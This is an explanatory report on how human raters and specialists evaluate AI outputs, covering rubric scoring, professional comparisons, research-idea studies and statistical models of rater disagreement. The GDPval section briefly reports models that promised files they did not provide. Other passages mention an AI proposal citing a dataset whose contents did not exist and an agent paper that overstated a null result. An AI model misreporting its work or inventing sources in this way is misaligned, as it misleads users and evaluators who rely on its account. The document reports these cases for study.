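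However, a total score can hide a dangerous omission. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower. Models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. A rubric for the vertigo question might give three of its 20 points for telling the user to get urgent help if they also have weakness on one side or trouble speaking. An answer without that warning could still score 17, even though a user having a stroke would need the warning more than anything else in the answer. The evaluator should report scores on such critical criteria separately.

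Per-prompt rubrics can also penalise a sound answer that their writers didn't think of. If the physician writes "recommends the Epley manoeuvre", the Semont answer loses points. "Recommends a head manoeuvre" would also accept the invented one. "Correctly describes an established manoeuvre" would accept both real ones and reject the invented one, but graders would need to know which manoeuvres are established, which the rubric was supposed to tell them. The physician could list the acceptable answers, but a model may still give a good one that isn't on the list. Graders therefore need a way to mark an answer as "not covered, possibly right" and send it back to a physician.

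Two physicians might also write different rubrics for the same conversation. To test how much this matters, a developer can have a second physician write rubrics for a sample of conversations without seeing the first set, then check whether the same outputs still score highest.

### Professionals who compare finished work

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, professionals compare finished work. The first version has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work after seeing the request and any reference files. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

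The strongest of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional 47.6% of the time. All seven are more than a year old, so the evidence about the graders is now more useful than the models' ranking.

Two graders judging the same piece of work agreed about 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Graders choosing at random would have agreed at least 50% of the time, so the equivalent of kappa is at most 0.42. The writers who judged literary passages in the MFA experiment reached 0.41. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but having facts to check doesn't seem to have made professional documents much easier to agree about. Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so they might well agree less about the better models of 2026.

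According to the graders' explanations, Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't provide it, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. A careful non-specialist could find many of these faults, so an evaluator could save money by having non-specialists check the work first and sending specialists only what passes.

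Formatting can also affect how specialists judge the content. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to look at its own pages as images and fix any errors, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. In the same instructions, they also told it to check for correctness and avoid wordiness, so better formatting may explain only part of the rise.

A win rate also counts every loss the same. Other professionals reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and judged about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. They judged about another 26% unfit for use. Their most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was usable but the human's was better. For about 23% of the losses, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

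An unconventional answer is more likely to do well in a blind comparison than under a rubric, because graders have no preset list of what an answer must contain. They can also respond to qualities they would struggle to describe, like the concepts that Spangher and colleagues found hard to convey in words. But they may still expect the usual approach. A company might ask, for example, whether the break clause in its lease lets it leave its office this year. A human lawyer analyses the clause over four pages and concludes that it doesn't. A model reaches the same conclusion in one paragraph, then adds that the company may be able to transfer the lease to another tenant. One grader might mark the model's memo down for straying from the question, while another might think it the only one that helps the client. Neither finds out whether a transfer would have worked, because the evaluation ends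 once they have chosen.

The first version of GDPval also leaves out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or talking to other people. In such tasks, a professional may have good reasons to depart from the usual approach, such as knowing that a particular landlord always agrees to a transfer.

### Research ideas at first sight

Research ideas are harder to rate than memos because they are supposed to be new, and nobody knows yet whether they will work. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared human and AI ideas in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. They paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. The system generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, discarded near-duplicates,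 and ranked the remaining 200 or so to find the best.

An AI model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, so that reviewers couldn't identify the author from the writing. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI ideas apart were right only half the time. The 79 researchers who reviewed the proposals didn't know where they came from. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

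The human ideas probably weren't the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The experiment therefore compares the top-ranked AI ideas from a large pool with what a researcher can come up with in ten days.

The reviewers' overall scores correlated with their novelty scores (0.73) but barely with their feasibility scores (0.10). In the medical school's grant competition, experts gave the most novel proposals low scores. The two results are compatible because the grant researchers measured novelty from keywords, while each reviewer here scored both novelty and overall quality. A reviewer who liked an idea might have raised both scores.

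The reviewers also agreed very little. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and tested whether the other half's scores separated them in the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure gives 66.0% for reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for a set of papers at ICLR 2024, both AI conferences where reviewers read finished papers.

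### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out some of these ideas. Each received a random idea from their preferred topics, without knowing whether a person or an AI had thought of it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

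| Average score out of 10 | 19 human ideas: as proposals | 19 human ideas: after the work | 24 AI ideas: as proposals | 24 AI ideas: after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas then scored higher on all four measures, but with only 43 projects this reversal could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, because that finding comes from comparing each idea's scores before and after.

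Expected effectiveness fell because reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the experiments would succeed, while reviewers of the papers could see the results. Some AI proposals had also called for work that the researchers carrying them out did not do. One planned to have native speakers rate a model's answers in several languages, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell further than those of the human ideas.

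The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because trying a method doesn't make it less original. Other researchers may have published similar work in the meantime, but the human ideas were just as old by then. Perhaps a full paper makes it easier to recognise an old method under a new name, or reviewers are less willing to call something novel once they know it didn't work. The people who carried out the human ideas also spent about 19 hours longer on them, which could have made those papers better. However, reviewers found both groups about equally faithful to the original ideas and rated their code the same.

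A proposal's novelty score did little to predict how novel reviewers would find the finished project. The correlation between the two scores was −0.08 for human ideas and −0.02 for AI ideas. Some human ideas rose and others fell, and because these changes cancelled out, the steady average doesn't mean that the first scores were accurate. With so few projects, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4, and disagreement among reviewers would hide part of any real link.

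First-sight ratings can therefore show which source's proposals seem more novel on average, but they are a poor way to choose which idea to pursue. They might be better if raters had to name the closest existing work before giving a score. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to explain why a method wasn't new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so ideas from newer models might do better when someone tries them.

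### Authors who had answered the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent's papers reviewed by researchers who already knew the questions very well. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in tables of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional computing power to write its own paper. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a conference.

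An original paper still fails if its conclusions don't follow from its evidence. Reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas two out of six overall and the other paper one out of six. The personas paper got its highest mark, three out of four, for originality, but its reviewer called the experiments "bizarre". The other paper's reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

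These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Like the author of a rubric, they might have mistaken a different approach for a wrong one. But both reviewers were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and found minor results that interested them. Anyone can also check that both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

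The agents could ask another AI model to review their drafts, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The AI reviewer raised many of the same faults as the human reviewers, though Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it might reject everything. The human reviewers were better at deciding which faults mattered. The AI reviews mentioned that the agents had relied on hand-picked or artificial examples, but listed this fault alongside many trivial complaints, while the human reviewers treated it as one of the worst problems.

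Two papers are too few to show how well agents do research in general. A third specialist who had never worked on either question could help test for bias by reviewing the agent's paper and the original without being told which was which.

### How far peer reviewers agree

Kirgis and colleagues avoided ordinary peer review partly because its results are so variable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun. For both figures to be true, each committee must have accepted about a quarter of the papers. Chance alone would then produce agreement on 62.5% of them:

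κ = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33

That is the agreement between whole committees, and individual reviewers agree less. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel's 2010 meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal peer review found a mean kappa of 0.17. If we take that as a rough estimate of one reviewer's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a panel of three a reliability of 0.38. A panel would need 20 reviewers to reach 0.80.

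One specialist's decision to accept or reject an unusual answer is therefore weak evidence of the answer's quality. A developer can also exploit the variability. Because an AI system can write papers cheaply, its developer could submit 50, announce the one that a conference accepted and never mention the others. Anyone who cites an acceptance as evidence of a model's ability should say how many of the model's papers were submitted.

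### A procedure for specialist outputs

The evaluator should first match each output to a rater who works on that kind of problem. The lease memo needs a property lawyer, since a criminal lawyer may know little about break clauses. It also helps to ask raters how well they know the subject of each output, as Si and colleagues did, because people with the same job title can specialize in different subjects.

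Before anyone gives a score, the evaluator separates the claims that somebody can check from those that need judgement. The model's lease memo might contain these four statements:

| Statement | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| "The break clause can't be used before 2029." | Anyone can read the clause. |
| "Courts have enforced clauses like this one strictly." | A lawyer or law librarian can look up the cases and make sure they exist. |
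| "The landlord can't unreasonably refuse a transfer." | A property lawyer has to read the lease alongside the local law. |
| "A transfer is the company's best option." | This is a judgement, and two good lawyers might disagree about it. |

Checking first keeps a specialist from admiring an argument based on a case that never happened. It would also have helped with the research ideas. A researcher carrying out one AI proposal discovered that the ethical dilemmas it was supposed to use from a named dataset didn't exist. A reviewer could have found that out in a few minutes.

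Raters should be able to decline one question and still rate the rest of the output. A general reader can say that a lease memo is clear but answer "can't judge" on the law, and the evaluator then sends the legal question to someone else.

When an answer surprises the first specialist, a second should judge it without seeing the first one's score. The first specialist also writes down what would have to be true for the answer to be right. For the Semont manoeuvre, that might be "this is a recognised treatment", which the second specialist can confirm or look up. A second opinion is needed even when the first specialist loves the surprising answer, because an exciting proposal may depend on work that nobody will do.

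The evaluator should also keep the original ratings and compare them with what happens later. For research ideas, a two-day trial of the central method takes much less time than a hundred-hour project and may be enough to show that an idea is hopeless. For the lease memo, a law firm could look at how similar transfers turned out. In medicine, the comparison has to come from published trials and guidelines, because nobody should try an unproven treatment on patients to settle a disagreement between raters. A single outcome can mislead, since good ideas sometimes fail through bad luck or poor work. But if the ideas that raters called promising do no better than the rest over several dozen ideas, the evaluator should stop using that score to choose between them.

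## Finding out why raters disagree

Six raters score the opening of a spy story out of five. Three give it a 5 and three give it a 1. The same six then read a heist story, and all give it a 3. Both stories average 3, although no one gave the spy story a 3.

Six raters disagree about a story in which, by the second paragraph, a spy has checked his watch nine times and the narrator has named the make each time. The high scorers found this funny. The low scorers called it repetitive, and one said it read like an advertisement. The user had asked for a parody two messages earlier, but the rating form showed only the last message, which asked for a spy story. The evaluator explains this to all six raters and asks them to score the story again.

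| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Rater 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist story | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Spy story, first score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Spy story, second score | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The three low scorers now give the story an average of 4.3, and no two raters are more than a point apart. The raters originally disagreed because those three judged a parody by the standard for a serious thriller.

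Telling raters that a story is a parody also hints that they marked it too low, so they may raise their scores for that reason alone. To check, the evaluator could give the same explanation for a parody that isn't funny. If its scores rise just as much, the raters are probably following the hint. Another option is to show the spy story to new raters and tell half of them from the start what the user wanted.

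If the six had repeated their first scores after the explanation, taste would have been the more likely reason for the disagreement. They might still have been unfamiliar with the genre, since someone who has never read a spy novel can know that a story is a parody without seeing what it makes fun of.

The first scores are still worth keeping because they show that half of the raters missed the joke when they weren't told to expect one. Magazine editors planning to print the story without a label would want to know that.

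### Six causes and how to separate them

A wrong category is one of six common reasons for disagreement:

| Cause | How it shows in the data | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Different categories assumed | Scores for a few outputs split into high and low, and the reasons describe different kinds of text | Tell every rater what kind of text the user wanted and ask for a new score. The gap closes. |
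| Vague criterion | Raters disagree about one criterion on most outputs but agree about the others | Ask each rater what the criterion means, then reword it and add examples. Agreement improves on new outputs. |
| Harsh or lenient rater | One person's scores are lower or higher than everyone else's by a similar amount on nearly every output | Compare raters' averages on outputs they have all scored. Adjusting for the difference removes most of the disagreement. |
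| Carelessness | Very short reading times, long runs of the same score, reasons that would fit any text | Ask something with a definite answer, such as what the spy keeps checking. The rater often gets it wrong. |
| No real opinion | An attentive rater's scores for the same output change from one day to the next | Repeat the output later and offer "no preference" as an answer. The rater passes the factual questions but changes the score or takes the option. |
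| Taste | A rater differs from the others on particular outputs, and gives reasons that fit the text | Repeat the output after ruling out the other causes. The rater gives much the same score again. |

Disagreement can have several causes at once, so it makes sense to start with the quickest checks. Reading the raters' reasons and looking at how long they took requires almost no time, while collecting repeat ratings takes hours of paid work.

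Even a striking pattern of disagreement can have more than one explanation. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. One expert gave 332 of 360 answers (92%) a 2 for keeping suitable boundaries, while another used 3, 4 and 5. The first expert also gave low marks for empathy and high marks for potential harm. The paper attributes the difference to fundamentally different standards. That is plausible, because a careless rater would be unlikely to score low on quality and high on harm. But general harshness would produce the same pattern, and the first expert's boundary scores hardly distinguished between the answers. Asking the experts to rate a few answers written to have good boundaries would help. If the first expert still gave them a 2, harshness or a different idea of boundaries would be more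 likely than a fair verdict on the original answers.

A vague criterion can also go unnoticed because raters agree about it. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a large collection of social media comments that people had rated for hatefulness. The collection's builders reduced the answers to a question about genocide from five to two after finding that the steps between the five didn't work properly for human raters. When nine AI models answered the original questions for the paper, a question about violence had the same problem, with its steps out of order. The models still agreed on that question at a level most researchers would consider respectable (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758).

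### What a score is made of

A simple way to separate harshness from the other causes is to treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + output quality + rater leniency + rater-by-output interaction + residual error

Output quality is how far an output's average score is above or below the overall average, and leniency is how far a rater's average score is above or below it. The interaction is a rater's particular reaction to one output, such as rater 4's dislike of the spy story. Residual error is the part of a score that would change if the same rater scored the same output again.

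A rater has to score many outputs before anyone can measure their leniency. Across the two stories, raters 1 to 3 average 4 and raters 4 to 6 average 2, so the first three count as lenient by one point and the others as harsh by one point. This attributes half of the split over the spy story to leniency, although the raters agreed perfectly about the heist. If they score eight more stories and give all of them a 3, their averages become 3.2 and 2.8. Leniency then accounts for only 0.2 of the 2 points between each rater's score for the spy story and the average, and the other 1.8 points are interaction or error.

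Subtracting averages assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Psychologists who analyse exam marks often use a many-facet Rasch model instead, which predicts how likely a rater is to give one score instead of the score below it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs in this form:

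ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. τ_k is how much harder it is to get score k than the score below it, which can differ between raters because some people avoid the ends of the scale. If an ordinary rater is equally likely to give a story a 3 or a 4, a rater whose severity is one unit higher has odds of e^(−1), or 0.37, of choosing the 4 over the 3, which is a 27% chance when the choice is between those two scores.

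This version has no interaction term, but researchers can add one. *DRIVE-T* (2025), a paper on testing how well people read charts, calls this term a bias parameter and divides it by its standard error to see whether it is larger than chance would explain. The name is unfortunate for creative work because the "bias" may be a rater's honest taste.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the model on 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh. An AI model trained to copy human summaries had a higher raw average than one trained on human preferences. The order reversed in an analysis that ignored who the raters were, and the ranking changed more when the analysis included severity, so harsh raters don't explain all of the change. The adjusted ranking is less secure than the finding that raters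 differed, because the researchers had to fit the statistical model separately for each summarising system. They couldn't estimate a single version covering all the systems.

Rater severity can be separated from output quality only if raters score some of the same outputs. If raters 1 to 3 score only one AI model's stories and raters 4 to 6 score only another's, a gap between the two sets of scores could come from either the stories or the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters for each output, arranged so that no group of raters scores a set of outputs that nobody else scores.

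A quicker correction is to standardise the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) did this with people from different countries who rated AI music on several descriptions. Country had a clear effect on the ratings overall before standardising, with an effect size (partial η²) of 0.069, but the effect fell below 0.001 afterwards. This was inevitable, because standardising gives every rater the same average. Countries still differed about as much as before in which descriptions they rated highly, and that difference can't come from one country simply giving higher numbers.

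Standardising can also erase a real difference. If one rater happened to get the ten worst stories, their low average was accurate. Raters need to score the same outputs, or random samples from the same set, before anyone adjusts their scores.

### Why some outputs need a second rating

After adjusting for severity, rater 4's score for the spy story is still 1.8 points below what the other scores predict. We can't tell from a single score whether rater 4 dislikes the story or was in a bad mood that morning. If rater 4 scores it again a week later, another 1 suggests a stable reaction, while a 4 suggests that much of the first score was error.

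The same reasoning works for a whole panel. Suppose every rater scores a sample of stories twice, and the evaluator subtracts the effects of story quality and rater leniency from each round's scores. If what remains correlates at 0.3 between the two rounds, about 30% of the remaining variation is raters' stable taste for particular stories and 70% is error. With only one round, the evaluator couldn't tell how much was taste and how much was error.

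*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) builds the same distinction into a general account of labelling. In one of its illustrations, a person without medical training twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D. In another, a person correctly says that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then later says it isn't. Both people make errors, because the claims are factual, but only the first person's error is stable. When someone judges a poem, the framework allows their stable answer to be correct for them, so only variation between their answers counts as error.

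In an experiment with 110 people and 220 photographs of European landmarks, *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) found that ratings repeated more than five times no longer gave valid results. A story about a spy and his watch is much easier to remember than one of several pictures of the Eiffel Tower. A rater who remembers giving the story a 1 may repeat the score just to be consistent. It is probably best to repeat about one output in ten, only once and after at least a week, without telling raters which ones. Even then, a changed score isn't always an error, because people sometimes notice more on a second reading.

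Asking raters to score the same outputs again won't reveal a vague criterion either. If one rater takes "original" to mean "surprising" and another takes it to mean "not copied", each may still be consistent with their own earlier scores.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Some people have no stable opinion to repeat. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers who train models on human ratings seldom check for this. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political question months apart were only weakly related. People without an opinion still answer to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

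Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude has no opinion behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread question. A genuine preference should stay much the same over time and when the wording changes.

PRISM is a public set of conversations that people scored out of 100. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical PRISM exchanges scored by the same person, 136 pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to an exchange in which the user typed "Hello" and the AI replied with a greeting and an offer of help. In another case, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the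 second.

Of those 136 pairs, 44 involved exactly the same text. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 were in the sample because their scores had changed by at least 15 points, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate of how often ratings in general have no opinion behind them. The classification is also partly circular. It distinguishes non-attitudes from constructed preferences by whether the text gives anyone a reason to have an opinion, which helps explain why all the inconsistent scores for generic greetings were classified as non-attitudes.

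In PluriHarms, another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. For differently worded requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, mostly because the consistent people gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency pulls results in one direction. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore favour people who use one end of the scale over people who use all of it.

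They acknowledge that inattention is a simpler explanation, but reply that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. That makes carelessness less likely to be the whole cause, though someone can pass a check and still not pay attention to the next greeting.

Constructed preferences matter most for creative work. Few people have a settled view on whether a sonnet can be about a parking ticket, so raters have to form one while reading. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can still be reasonable, for example when someone would choose poem A over poem B in 75% of contexts. It becomes a problem when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which poem was on the left. The evaluator can test for this by showing some pairs again with the sides swapped.

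### Agreement among creative professionals

Some researchers argue that disagreement among creative professionals is valuable in itself. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 28 professionals from 13 countries who judged AI-made landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The work had three stages: ideation, when a designer looks for a direction; mockup, when the idea takes shape; and refinement, when it needs only small corrections. For each prompt, the professionals compared the outputs of four AI models in pairs and explained their choices. They then rated each output from 1 to 5 on adherence to the prompt, usability and visual appeal. They didn't know which model had made which output.

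For advertising images, agreement between evaluators (Kendall's W) rose from 0.345 to 0.436 and then to 0.549 over the three stages. About 34% of comments mentioned typography at refinement, up from 3% at ideation. For landing pages, agreement fell from 0.484 to 0.293, then rose to 0.333. By refinement, all four models were producing working pages, and evaluators increasingly cited personal preference to explain their rankings.

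Hopkins and colleagues conclude that professionals agree where they share standards and disagree where their tastes differ. Developers should therefore make models reliable where professionals agree and adjustable where they don't. The evaluators' comments give some support for attributing disagreement to taste. One evaluator thought an image looked like luxury fashion photography while another thought it looked cheap, and neither seems to have misread the brief.

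The agreement figures are harder to interpret. With five people on a panel, W would average about 0.2 if everyone ranked at random. W can be converted into the average correlation between two evaluators' rankings, where m is the number of evaluators:

r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With five evaluators, agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.44 for advertising images and fell from 0.36 to 0.17 for landing pages. Even the highest of these values is modest, and replacing one person on such a small panel could change agreement noticeably.

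Hopkins and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha for each model at each stage of each kind of work. Of these 60 values, 21 are between −0.1 and 0.1, and 12 are negative. Only one is above 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. For landing pages at ideation, all four alphas are close to zero, although W was higher there than at the later stages. This is probably because W measures how similarly evaluators ranked the four models' outputs, while an alpha for a single model measures whether they agreed about which of that model's outputs were better. If a model's pages were all about equally good, its alpha could be close to zero even when evaluators ranked the models similarly.

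A near-zero alpha could therefore mean differing tastes, careless ratings or outputs of similar quality. Similar quality may explain the fall in agreement on landing pages, where the four models' ratings didn't differ significantly at the mockup and refinement stages. The same was true in four of the other 13 combinations of work and stage. Evaluators still had to pick a winner from every pair, and people choosing between equally good pages will disagree even if they have identical tastes. Repeat ratings could have shown whether each evaluator had a lasting favourite, but the study didn't collect any.

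Agreement doesn't prove that raters share a standard either, since five designers may all prefer a layout only because it is familiar. Hopkins and colleagues say that evaluators agreed more about following the prompt than about visual appeal. That would be good evidence for their view, but their tables don't give separate agreement figures for the two criteria.

All five authors work for Contra, a network of freelance creatives, and they recruited the evaluators from that network. Such a company benefits from the conclusion that no single score can replace professionals' individual judgement. Others can check the conclusion against the data Contra has published, but by the paper's count the released files contain only 3,174 of the study's 5,940 pairwise judgements.

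### Business experts and their own standards

A better way to test whether disagreement is orderly is to check if a person's past scores help predict their next ones. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), experts gave 3,109 scores to 307 product ideas that AI systems had based on patents. They scored six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Agreement (alpha) was often close to zero. For ideas based on language-technology patents, it was 0.48 for market size and 0.33 for innovativeness, but −0.03 for technical validity and −0.23 for whether customers needed the product.

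Hirota and colleagues found more agreement when they compared only which ideas two experts had put in the upper half of their scores. They divided the number of ideas both experts favoured by the number at least one favoured. They take the result as a sign that the experts had different but orderly standards. But this measure looks better than it should beside alpha, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and this one doesn't. Two people who each picked half the ideas at random would get about 0.33, and the reported values include 0.33 and 0.42 as well as 0.71.

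The prediction test is more convincing. Hirota and colleagues asked AI models to predict an expert's scores after seeing up to nine scored examples. An aggregate judge saw examples scored by other experts, and a personalised judge saw examples scored by that expert. With most models and qualities, the personalised judge's predictions were closer to the expert's scores.

Severity could explain much of that advantage. One expert gave an idea for customising medical record software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalised judge also gave it a 2 and the aggregate judge gave it a 4, although the two judges described the idea in similar terms. The personalised judge may have learned only that this expert gives low scores. But the advantage also appeared when Hirota and colleagues compared which ideas were in the upper half of each expert's own scores, which removes most of the effect of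 severity. For technical validity, the overlap with the experts was 0.71 for the personalised judge and 0.59 for the aggregate judge. At least some experts seem to have had consistent preferences of their own.

The aggregate judge did better on innovativeness, one of the qualities that experts agreed about most, which makes sense because other people's scores are more useful when people share a standard. With GPT-5 mini, the personalised judge was clearly ahead of the aggregate judge on three qualities, slightly ahead on a fourth, about level on innovativeness, and behind on competitive advantage. Its alpha with the experts never exceeded 0.40, so nine examples convey some of an expert's standards but leave out a lot.

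### Average, model groups or keep every rating

Researchers disagree about what to do with differences that remain after these checks.

Averaging works best when raters are trying to measure the same thing, because errors in different directions then cancel out. A developer choosing between two models also needs a single answer. But for the first scores of the spy story, adding more raters would have made the average more precise without correcting it.

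Modelling groups means reporting, or training on, separate results for different kinds of people. This is clearly right when the evaluator chose the groups to suit the question being studied, as with trained and general readers. It is riskier to assume that age or nationality will explain any disagreement. *Who and What?* (2026) found that differences in labelling came less from raters' characteristics alone than from how individuals reacted to particular items.

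Raters' tastes may vary continuously instead of falling into groups. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten datasets with about 20,000 raters, including ratings of faces, photographs, artworks and jokes. In the main set of artworks, people differed most in how much they preferred figurative or abstract art. About 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the average, but they formed the tail of one continuous distribution, not a separate group. Age, sex and interest in art predicted little about a person's position in this distribution.

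When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, that tail almost disappeared. So disagreement depended on the raters as well as the art. The datasets contain no AI writing, and their only texts are jokes, so poems might divide people differently. Still, an evaluator who splits readers into "traditional" and "experimental" groups should first check that the scores have a gap in the middle.

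Keeping every rating avoids deciding too early what a disagreement means. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because disagreement implies that the views can't all be right. It assumes that people usually give their best judgement, and that differences can come from an ambiguous text or from several answers being correct. A developer who keeps the individual scores can train a model to predict the whole spread of ratings, or to adapt to one user. Some evidence suggests that individuals are distinctive enough for this. In a dataset examined by *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Agreement between pairs, measured by kappa, was only 0.31 to 0.41, but each person had habits, such as choosing "neutral" more often than the others did.

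The objection to keeping every rating is that this includes careless ones and the three scores for "Hello". A model trained to reproduce that spread would learn the noise as if it were a range of opinions. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) sensibly avoids assuming in advance that variation is either signal or noise. Chew and colleagues offer a way to test whether a task behaves as if it has one shared answer or different answers for different people, which can help developers choose between pooling scores and personalising them.

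Much of the dispute can be avoided because storing ratings and reporting them are separate decisions. The evaluator should store every score with a code for the rater, the time taken, the reason given and a note of any repeats. They can then exclude ratings that fail a check, adjust for how harshly each rater scores, and publish an average together with the spread. If the remaining disagreement is stable, the average shouldn't appear alone. For the spy story, the report would give the second scores as the verdict on the parody and the first as a measure of how many readers recognised it.

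Stored ratings also need protection. Higashi's method could estimate someone's preferences from 10 to 20 judgements, and he withheld the individual profiles because people might misuse them in hiring or surveillance. A rater who scores a few hundred poems reveals much more, so the evaluator should store names separately from scores and tell raters how long the records will be kept.
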